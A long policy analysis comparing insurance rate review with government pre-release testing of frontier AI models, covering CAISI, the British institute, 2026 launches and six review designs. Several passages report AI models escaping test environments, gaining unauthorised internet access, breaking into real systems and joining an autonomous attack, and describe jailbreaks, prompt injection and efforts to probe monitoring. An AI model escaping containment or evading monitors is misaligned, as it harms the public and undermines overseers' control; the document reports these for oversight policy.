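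*Review Of Anthem Blue Cross 2010 Rate Increases* (Axene, Fritz and colleagues, 2010) reports five errors by Anthem, two of them material. Anthem had assumed that medical costs would grow by 19.8 percent a year. That figure was supposed to exclude the effect of customers getting older, but Anthem had failed to remove it and so counted aging twice. Correcting this and some smaller mistakes in the same calculation lowered the growth rate to 16.7 percent. At that rate, $100 of claims would grow to $159 after three years instead of $172. The other material error overstated how much costs had already risen by September 2009, when the forecast began.

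The table shows how much Anthem could have raised premiums while still paying out the share of premiums promised in its filing. It also shows what the lifetime loss ratio for SmartSense, an Anthem product, would have been with the increase as filed.

| Calculation | Average increase | SmartSense loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthem's filing | 25.4% | 75.2% |
| Anthem's method with the errors corrected | 15.2% | 67.9% |
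| The reviewers' best estimates | 14.5% | 67.6% |
| The reviewers' lowest reasonable cost estimates | 8.9% | 64.9% |

Most of the reduction came from correcting mistakes. The remaining differences were matters of judgment that could also have been decided in Anthem's favor. With the highest cost estimates the reviewers considered reasonable, SmartSense would have had a loss ratio of 72 percent and passed the legal test.

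Even on the corrected figures, only one of the seven products in the filing fell below 70 percent, but Anthem withdrew the increases for all seven on April 29. Its parent company, WellPoint, called the errors "inadvertent miscalculations." Anthem later asked for an average increase of 14 percent and a maximum of 20 percent, according to the National Health Policy Forum's *Individual and Small-Group Market Health Insurance Rate Review and Disclosure*. The review's effect went well beyond the state's legal power. Anthem faced a public finding of error that it couldn't easily dispute while national politicians were watching.

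The review took about ten weeks, so a 30-day deadline would have expired in mid-March, and Anthem had originally planned to start the increase even earlier, on March 1. If it had, a customer who had been paying $300 a month would have paid $376 instead of the $346 that the corrected figures supported, and would have overpaid by about $61 by the time of the withdrawal. The delay also cost Anthem money. Over the same two months, it gave up about $91 from that customer that the corrected figures supported, and WellPoint's chief executive complained to investors that the delay had worsened the company's losses on individual coverage.

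Axene and colleagues assumed that Anthem's data were complete and accurate, although they matched its claims to the company's ledger. A government office that read an AI developer's test results without running its own tests would depend on the developer in much the same way. It could catch a faulty inference from a score but would probably miss a badly run experiment.

A second insurer, Aetna, soon withdrew a proposed increase averaging 19 percent for 65,000 individual customers in California. Its own staff and a consultant working for the state had found several arithmetic errors, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Aetna Scraps 19% Rate Increase for Individual Policyholders*. Aetna's staff may have looked harder because of what had happened to Anthem. If so, a careful review also benefits customers of companies that the reviewer never examined.

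### Routine review of health insurance

Anthem's filing got ten weeks of expert attention because a commissioner distrusted it, but most filings get less. The National Health Policy Forum describes a 2011 survey by federal auditors, in which Texas officials said department actuaries checked every assumption in every health insurance filing they reviewed. Pennsylvania officials compared new filings with earlier ones but lacked the capacity to examine them all in detail. Missouri officials looked through what insurers sent and said they had no authority to do more. The auditors found that states' practices didn't always match their legal powers.

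The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health law, tried to improve rate review by offering states $250 million in grants. The federal government also assessed each state's program, and by August 2011 it had judged 42 states effective across the individual and small-group markets. The criteria covered the data a state received, the factors it considered, whether it reached a decision under a legal standard, and how it informed the public. They didn't include how often reviewers caught errors, so a state could meet them all and still approve a forecast that counted aging twice.

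### Rejecting a rate already in use

File and use depends on the regulator's power to reject a rate later. Regulators publish little about how often they reject rates this way, and less about refunds. Texas is a partial exception. Its regulators formally disapproved no rate filings in 2025 but questioned most of them, so they were reviewing what insurers filed. The state's figures don't show how many customers had paid a rate that an insurer later withdrew.

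A count of refunds would be just as hard to interpret. Insurers often seek early approval for large increases, so the rates most likely to need a refund may take effect only after a regulator has agreed to them.

The Affordable Care Act added a form of review with no power of rejection. From September 2011, insurers had to justify increases of 10 percent or more in individual and small-group premiums, and state or federal reviewers decided whether each increase was unreasonable. If state law allowed it, the insurer could still charge an increase found unreasonable. It then had ten days to send the federal government a response to the finding, and had to keep the finding and the response on its website for at least three years.

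OpenAI's proposal for CAISI works nearly the same way, with a public finding and a public reply but no veto. The earlier comparison of health premiums is mildly discouraging for this design, because premiums kept rising in states that couldn't block an increase. The disclosure rule was new, but publication alone seems to have restrained insurers less than it restrained Anthem.

### How regulators examine pricing models

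In insurance, the work most like reading AI evaluations is reviewing the predictive models that insurers use to decide how much more or less than average each customer should pay. Most are generalized linear models (GLMs), which estimate how much one characteristic, such as a driver's age, changes expected claims when the others stay the same. Most state insurance departments don't have many people who can check these models, so in 2019 the NAIC started a shared service that reviews them for any state that signs an agreement.

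NAIC's *Increasing Speed to Market* (2022), a set of training slides from the review team, shows what a reviewer looks for. In one sample table, an insurer multiplies the base price for a group of drivers by 0.9. Its model supports 0.704, and it proposes 0.8. On a base price of $1,000, these drivers pay $900 now and would pay $800 under the proposal, while the data support $704. The filing has to explain why the insurer departed from its model. A reviewer who saw only the current and proposed prices would think the drivers were simply getting a discount.

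The team also checks whether the insurer tested the model on data that wasn't used to build it, since a model nearly always looks accurate on the claims it learned from. A model that works nationally can fail in a single state, so the reviewers want results for the state where the insurer is filing. They also ask for a plain explanation of why each characteristic should affect risk, and a correlation in the data isn't enough.

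In comments collected in NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), a trade association for mutual insurers objects that such explanations are subjective and that insurers choose variables because they correlate with claims. Another association says that a table of factors makes sense for a GLM but means little for a neural network or a model that combines thousands of decision trees. NAIC has written separate checklists for these newer models, covering the model's purpose, the data behind it and how the insurer tested it.

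The service is small. The 2022 slides list six people, including an administrative assistant, and 60 reviews in 2021 and early 2022. Forty-six were of traditional GLMs and only two were of neural networks. The team writes a technical report for the state and marks points that need attention. It doesn't recommend approval or rejection, or separately test whether a model disadvantages legally protected groups, and leaves those decisions to state officials.

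A draft of the team's manual (NAIC, 2025) explains how the team rations its reviews. A state first checks a shared database to see whether another state has already had the model reviewed. If not, the team replies within two business days with a completion date, which the state can accept or decline. The team concentrates on the 20 largest insurance groups and on outside vendors operating in at least ten states. Each state can request two initial reviews a month. The team keeps at least four places a month open for states that must answer a filing quickly, often within 30 days, but two such states could fill that minimum.

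The draft also shows that when staff are short, the team skips reports it used to write comparing an insurer's model in one state with the version it had already reviewed in another. It now writes them only if someone is free within 30 days of the request. An AI evaluator who checked an early snapshot of a model would need the same kind of comparison to know whether the findings applied to the released version.

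The mutual insurers' association says that, in its members' experience, NAIC's reviews tend to be slower than the states' own. Allstate asked to see the reports on its models, which go only to regulators, so that it could improve later filings. The other association questioned the focus on large companies, which can afford better modelers, and suggested giving priority to companies with weak controls or many complaints.

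According to NAIC's *2025 annual report* (2025), the team has since cut the number of reports a filing needs and can better serve states with 30-day deadlines. The report gives no average times. It also omits the number of models insurers changed because of a review, which would show whether the service catches much.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has worked to review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals began to bunch in the weeks before these deadlines. They compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

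| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The company stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 percent of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn. But the interval is so wide that the true figure could be below 3 percent or as high as 36 percent. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the estimate a lot.

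FDA staff wrote to the same journal that the data contained errors and that they had found no significant link in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected their data and said the pattern remained. A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline.

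The drugs approved just before their deadlines may have been harder cases. A drug that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches and more likely to cause problems later, even if reviewers don't rush. If haste did cause the problems, that is worrying even for laws that don't treat a missed deadline as approval. Missing an FDA deadline doesn't approve a drug, but the agency had other reasons to finish on time, including the need for Congress to renew the fee program every five years.

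### Patent examiners given less time

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) largely avoid the problem of hard cases by following the same reviewers as their time shrinks. Their article, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, uses about 1.4 million US patent applications. The patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion. If a mid-level examiner gets 20 hours to review an invention, a junior one gets about 29 and a senior one about 15.

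As patent examiners moved from the junior grade to the senior one, the share of applications they granted rose by roughly 10 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since the European and Japanese patent offices were less likely to grant the matching applications.

Promotion changes an examiner's hours, but senior examiners also have more experience, and the most senior can approve applications without a supervisor's signature. Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of experience and found that grant rates rose around promotions, so experience is an unlikely explanation. Greater independence is harder to rule out at the top grades. This is still stronger evidence than the drug study, because the sample is far larger and the study compares each examiner's decisions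 before and after promotion.

Time pressure favored approval partly because of how patent review works. An examiner who rejects an application must write out the reasons, and the applicant can amend it and try again, so granting it is the quickest way to finish. Insurance reviewers with a deemer deadline face a similar temptation, since they need grounds to reject a rate but can approve it by doing nothing. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have nothing to approve. Staff who ran short of time would be more likely to skip the slowest tests, such as uplift trials, and a developer could then truthfully publish a report that found no serious problem.

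## What AI reviews have shown so far

Government testers have examined frontier models before release since 2024, and developers have used some of their findings to strengthen safeguards. Most of the results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often a finding changed a release. In 2026 the US government restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although no law required developers to get its approval. The delays most clearly tied to test results were Anthropic's own decisions.

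### Testing before release

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were never released to the public. Developers often supply a version without safeguards so testers can see what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

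Companies take part voluntarily and can stop at any time, and CAISI can't block a model's release. The official description of CAISI's work, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The description does not mention whether a model might act against its developer's intentions, a subject that takes up a large part of Anthropic's own reports.

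The best-documented benefit is finding weak safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the government testers found attacks that hid instructions in material the model was reading and others that disguised a forbidden request with a cipher. They also found universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards for many different requests. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

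Reviewers who get access before launch may still find serious flaws only after it. In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI study ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, before launch. OpenAI says CAISI found two serious security flaws when it later attacked the released version, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Review after release worked well in this case because OpenAI runs the product on its own servers and could fix it for everyone at once, which it couldn't have done for a model whose weights it had published.

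These accounts come mostly from the developers, who have more reason to describe flaws they fixed than flaws they did not. The accounts are good evidence that government testers can find problems the developers missed. They don't show what share of the problems the testers found, or how often a developer released a model despite a warning.

### How long testing takes

After its first year, Britain's AI Security Institute described three levels of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Worrying or surprising results at one level lead to more intensive tests at the next.

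| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Try by hand to bring out the model's full abilities, invent new attacks, and do some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Do full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift trials | Several weeks |

A fixed review period is therefore most likely to be too short for the models that need the most attention. Suppose the automated tests take 4 days, the standard tests 10 and the elevated tests 21. A model that raises no concern in the automated tests is finished in 4 days, while one that raises concerns in both the automated and standard tests needs 35, which is longer than the 30 days in the June executive order. Testers could save time by starting the slow tests at once, but experts would then spend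 weeks testing models that turned out not to need it.

The institute called its tiers an ideal it was still working toward and named tight deadlines before release as a key difficulty. It also considered the science too young for a test to certify that a model is safe. Testers can report that they found a dangerous ability or a way past a safeguard, but finding neither doesn't rule them out. An approval law would have to specify what a developer may do after an inconclusive result.

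### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank, also counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund, which brings its figure for CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding to about $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

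The budget also suggests that the staff is small. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. The Next Web reports a staff of fewer than 200, which may be true, but the actual number is probably far lower.

Forty evaluations between 2024 and May 2026 works out to between one and two a month, close to the earlier estimate of about two frontier models a month. CAISI would need plenty of spare capacity to finish evaluating that many models within 30 days. The comparison is rough, since one evaluation might involve a few days of automated tests and another several weeks of red teaming. CAISI also has to assess Chinese models and help write standards.

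CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable company stock to take the job. The White House removed him in April 2026, four days after he started, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now also runs CAISI. If experience at a leading developer disqualifies a candidate, CAISI will struggle to hire people who know how frontier models work.

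In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By November it had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the connection to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a well-funded tester can still face pressure over what it reports.

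### Secret findings and a secret framework

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt. Publication didn't stop entirely, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. This exception suggests that CAISI can still publish findings about foreign models, though one case isn't enough to show what the new policy is.

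There is a case for withholding some findings, because a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers until the developer fixed the weakness. But CAISI could publish the conclusion without the method, or wait for the fix and then publish both. A general halt to publication removes the public pressure that OpenAI's proposal for CAISI relies on, because a developer faces few questions about a finding that nobody outside the government sees.

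The rules for review are secret as well. The June order called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, and the administration met its internal deadline of August 1. Two days later, an official told reporters that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

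The White House had not done so by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). In early November, its Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

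Insurers have a similar complaint about states' unpublished "desk rules." An insurer can at least learn them from objections to dozens of its filings, but a new AI developer may release only one or two models a year, so the large companies that have read the framework start with an advantage. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether officials follow their own rules.

### The June shutdown of Anthropic's models

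The US government's strongest action of the year came after release. In June, a government order over a jailbreak forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launching them. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the government's view of the jailbreak and called the action disproportionate. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the government acted through an abrupt export ban. No federal AI law gave the government the power to withdraw a model.

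*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the events that led to the order. Whatever the merits of his warning, this is a haphazard way for the government to learn about a flaw. It might have had no warning if he hadn't called, and Amazon has business interests in AI that an official tester wouldn't have.

On June 26, about two weeks after the shutdown, the government gave some US companies access to Mythos, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The episode shows that a government can sometimes stop a model after its release. The shutdown worked because Anthropic controlled the servers, but customers who had begun relying on the models lost them without notice, which strengthens the case for finding such a flaw before launch.

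The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Claude Mythos Preview to more partners. The National Security Agency was already using the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after its release, according to IFP. A law that sends results to "the government" can leave out the officials who most need them.

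### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request grew out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

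OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department had cleared a wider release by July 8, ending a preview with about 20 vetted partners. The public waited about 12 days longer than the first partners. By the British institute's estimates, that is enough time for light or standard tests but not for an uplift trial, though government testing may have started before the preview.

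Press accounts describe a general worry that the model could help hackers, rather than a specific failed test. The 12 days were worthwhile if testers used them to find or fix something, or if partners used the model to repair their own software before attackers could get the model. The halt on CAISI's reports makes either benefit hard to confirm.

*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) links the administration's request to the June executive order. Review under that order is voluntary, but OpenAI waited for clearance. It may have had little choice, since the government had shut down a competitor's models less than two weeks earlier. Insurers make a similar calculation when they seek early approval for large rate increases.

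### American testers before British ones

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request by saying that the companies are American, and added that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

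The request was about which government would test first, and no evaluation result seems to have prompted it. It didn't delay the public launch, but it meant the British institute didn't get its usual chance to test before release. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

Reviewing in sequence can delay a release or cut the second review short, even if each review is quick. If US agencies take 20 days and the British institute then needs 20 more, a company that waits for both needs 40 days, and one that releases after 30 gives the British testers only 10. Testing at the same time would take 20 days. The US policy also puts the US office first, though it has an eighth of the British institute's budget, which makes delay for the British testers more likely. The policy's advantage is that fewer people have access to a sensitive model before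 US officials understand what it can do.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has twice held back a model because of its own evaluation results, starting with Claude Mythos Preview in April. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for a newer model because the company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said the delay could continue if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

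The table compares the year's restrictions on access.

| Start | Who wanted it | What access it restricted | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public access to Claude Mythos Preview | Its own test results | About two months, until it released a model of the same class |
| June | US government | All access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A disputed jailbreak | About two weeks before some US companies got Mythos |
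| June | US government | Wide access to GPT-5.6 | Concern about cyberattacks | About 12 days |
| September | US government | British testers' access to three new models | A policy of US testing first | Past launch day |
| November | Anthropic | Public access and some staff use of a new model | Classifiers below its standard | Six weeks, possibly longer |

These cases show that delays are practical, but they are a poor sample for judging whether delays help. Journalists are more likely to hear about a disputed shutdown than about a review that ended with a quiet fix and no delay. Several accounts rely on unnamed officials or on remarks to staff. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the same models had been released on time.

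Anthropic's delays are also weak evidence that developers can be left to decide for themselves. The company lost time to its competitors, and Amodei suggested that it wouldn't stand by while they overtook it. A company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop the next time. Amodei hoped that the November delay would encourage others to support a wider halt, and he suggested that Congress let CAISI decide when a pause in training is necessary.

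### Late and missing reports

Before California's law took effect, developers could also delay their own reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the first version experimental, and published a model card, a short account of the model and its tests, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

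Google relied on a definition of what counts as a release, and OpenAI on a definition of which models count as frontier. SB 53's definitions leave companies less room to interpret these terms, but a company could still use the law's exemption for development and evaluation to argue that an experimental version isn't yet deployed.

The first prominent dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about whether a company had kept its published commitments, rather than whether it had reported on time. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the group argued that under OpenAI's published framework this rating required extra safeguards against the model undermining human control. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the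 requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

An earlier deadline for the report wouldn't settle that kind of disagreement, because California has no official who decides what the framework means before release. The attorney general can sue afterwards, but a company can then defend itself with the vague wording it wrote. An insurance reviewer would object to such wording while the filing was still open.

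### Risks before public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 until October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

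OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the third day of that pause. A regulator who saw only the reports for those two launches might have learned nothing about a more capable model that had got past its limits the same week. In similar incidents over the summer, according to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some of them broke into real systems while pursuing a task.

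Charnock and colleagues propose reports that aren't tied to a model's release. The reports would cover any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, creating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems that run them. A model already on sale to the public can count, because a company may give its own copy far more access and independence than a customer would. System cards tend to miss this use because they describe how one new model was developed, while staff may use several older models in research every day.

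Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Starting to use a model such as Claude Mythos Preview internally would trigger a report, which would close the three-month gap that California's quarterly summaries can leave.

The full list of questions is long, so Charnock and colleagues choose four that they think would help most and burden companies least:

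- What worrying behavior does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal use?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The public would get a summary, while only regulators or trusted outside evaluators would see sensitive details, such as how a company monitors its models, which could help a model or an intruder avoid detection. A company that must disclose whatever it finds may also decide to look less closely, as in Figueroa and colleagues' model. Confidential review reduces the embarrassment of disclosure, but a company would still have to fear what the regulator might do.

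One weakness of a trigger based on "significant change" is that the developer decides whether a change qualifies. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring a new report whenever a change undermines the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe, or gives a model a new kind of privileged work. They concede that such changes could be frequent and that companies might rush the reports. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, which is a good reason to keep the 90-day limit as a minimum.

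They also acknowledge that outsiders can't verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. Given direct access, David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal use.

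In November Anthropic gave outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models from inside the company. It also said it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. That would allow time for review well before any public launch, and before a flawed model could affect its successors.

### Changes after release

The British institute recommends retesting whenever the risk might have grown. A developer can increase a model's abilities after release by connecting it to web search or other software, letting it handle longer documents, or training it further for a particular field. Customers who train the model themselves can also bring out abilities that the original tests missed.

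A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer. Outsiders may publish better software for running it as an agent that carries out tasks on its own, or discover a new way around its safeguards. The government learned of the jailbreak behind the June shutdown within three days of launch. Results that were accurate on launch day were then incomplete, and an earlier filing deadline would have changed that only if the testers had found the jailbreak themselves.

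*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 became available for US government work in early August, weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in an autonomous digital attack. An agency deciding whether to adopt it needed an account of that incident as well as the pre-release evaluation results.

CAISI is too small to repeat every test after every change. Its testers can instead rerun the institute's lighter tests in a few days and save red teaming for cases where the results change. But automated tests mostly detect changes in abilities that someone thought to measure. To learn about a new jailbreak or an attack in progress, a reviewer also depends on incident reports from developers, customers and outside researchers.

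## Comparing designs for the review of AI evaluation results

Insurance provides good evidence on how backlogs form and how companies and officials behave near a deadline, but weaker evidence on the harm from late review, because insurers can refund most overcharges. A comparison of review designs for AI has to start by identifying which of these findings would still hold for frontier models.

### Which insurance findings carry over

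Texas reviewed 2,078 rate filings in 2025, while CAISI might receive about 24 frontier models a year, plus updates. With so few cases, a government could give every model the weeks of expert attention that California gave Anthem's filing. But the office would have few chances to learn from its mistakes, and outsiders would have too few cases to tell whether it was slow or unfair. The workload is also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models between them on one day in September 2026. The findings about backlogs still apply, whatever kind of material the office reviews.

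Harm from AI is often harder to reverse than an insurance overcharge. An insurer can use its records to identify who should get a refund, but nobody can make stolen data secret again or recall every copy of a model's weights. Illinois has gone decades without approving car insurance rates, but its experience is weak evidence about a product whose harm may be permanent. A model that runs on the developer's servers is an intermediate case, because the developer can fix it for everyone at once. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents once it has published a model's weights, so incident reports can't make up for a late review of that model.

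Measurement is also less mature in AI. Actuaries share methods and have years of claims data, so reviewers could show that Anthem had counted aging twice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. About 98.2 percent of the pairings of model and test had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time. These are public results, and confidential reports to a regulator could be fuller. Still, a reviewer of AI evaluations will more often face a doubtful result than a provable mistake, which makes a refusal harder to defend.

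Public embarrassment helped persuade the health insurer Anthem to withdraw its rate increases, but a finding kept secret within the government puts no such pressure on an AI developer.

A national waiting period for AI models provides less protection than a state's delay of insurance rate increases. An insurer must follow California's rules to sell there, wherever its head office is, and an AI rule based on where a model is sold would have similar force, since few developers would give up the US or EU market. Delaying a rate increase protects the customers who would have paid it, but a delayed model may already be on sale abroad, where an attacker can use it against people in the country that is still waiting.

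### Timing and price control

A regulator with prior approval power can delay an insurer's price increase, and can also approve a smaller one than the insurer needs. Much of the harm blamed on prior approval, such as insurers leaving and customers ending up in residual markets, may come from holding prices down.

Suppose an insurer's costs rise by $80 per customer every year for five years. In one state, the regulator always allows the full increase but answers six months late. In another, the regulator answers the same day but allows only $50 of each $80. For simplicity, every customer's price changes as soon as the regulator answers.

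- With late answers, the insurer loses $40 per customer each year, or $200 over the five years.
- With low answers, it loses $30 in the first year, $60 in the second and $150 in the fifth, for a total of $450.

The second insurer has more reason to leave, although its regulator is never late.

The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Kelly, Kleffner and Li found that maximum prices enlarged Canadian residual markets while prior approval had no clear effect, and New Jersey attracted insurers while keeping prior approval. Caracciolo estimates that premium adjustments were about 2.1 percent smaller in Ontario, Alberta and the Atlantic provinces, where large changes need approval, than in three file-and-use provinces. This gap is not clear evidence against strict filing rules. Public insurers dominate the market in the three file-and-use provinces, so the comparison mixes filing rules with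 ownership. The study also measures how closely premiums followed claims, not how long reviews took, so a regulator who cut every request on the day it arrived could produce the same gap.

A regulator that can make a company wait can more easily demand other things, even if the wait itself does little damage. California's insurers waived their deadlines because the department could call a hearing while the old price stayed in place. An insurer already charging the new price has less to lose from a long dispute. The Canadian estimate for prior approval had a wide margin of error, so it doesn't show that approval is harmless.

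For AI, the counterpart of price control is the level of safety a reviewer demands. Voters pay insurance premiums, so political pressure usually pushes rates down. An AI reviewer could be pushed toward refusal after a frightening incident or toward approval when a rival country seems to be ahead. The insurance record gives little reason to fear early access to results, but more reason to worry about how officials might use an open-ended veto. A law can address that worry by limiting the grounds for refusal, without changing the filing date.

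### Six designs

The designs below differ in when developers file results, whether they must wait before release, and what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. In these designs, early filing means filing 30 days before release, and a deemer is a rule that treats a model as approved if the regulator hasn't responded within 30 days.

| Design | What the reviewer knows before the public is exposed | Who bears the cost of a slow review | What silence means | How the design could decay |
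|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report after release | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | The public | The model stays in use | Formality: reports arrive when the developer is already preparing a replacement |
| File at release | Almost nothing, because reading starts at launch | The public | The model stays in use | Formality: reports pile up unread |
| Early filing without approval | Whatever the reviewer finds in 30 days | The developer and its customers for 30 days, then the public | The model launches on schedule | Formality if nobody reads in time; obstacle if officials keep calling filings incomplete |
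| Approval without a deadline | Everything the review finds | The developer and its customers | The model stays off the market | Obstacle: a backlog works like a ban |
| Approval with a deemer | Everything, if the review finishes in time | The developer and its customers until the deadline, then the public | Approval | Formality when the office is busy; obstacle if officials pressure developers to waive the deadline |
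| Approval above a threshold | Everything for the riskiest models, and a first look at the rest | The developer and its customers above the threshold, the public below it | No launch above the threshold, launch on schedule below it | Formality if the threshold is too high; obstacle if it covers nearly every model |

Who is harmed by a delay also affects whether anyone complains. A developer will notice a backlog that keeps its product off the market, and will lobby for more reviewers or weaker rules. Few people will notice a pile of unread reports on models already in use, so an office that receives results at release can easily neglect them, particularly if it doesn't publish its findings.

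### One release under each design

Suppose a developer has its evaluation results on day 0 and plans to launch on day 14. The review takes 30 days, and the reviewer finds a serious flaw on the 20th day of reading, which is day 20 if the reviewer starts at once. The developer is willing to fix the flaw and needs nine days to do it. Under the rule for reports after release, the reviewer receives the results three weeks after launch. Under the threshold design, every developer files on day 0, but a model below the threshold can launch as planned.

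If the developer files at release on day 14, for example, the reviewer starts that day and finds the flaw on day 34, and the developer fixes it on day 43, so the public uses the flawed model for 29 days. If the developer has to file 30 days before release, it files on day 0, hears about the flaw on day 20, fixes it on day 29 and launches on day 30, 16 days later than in the first case.

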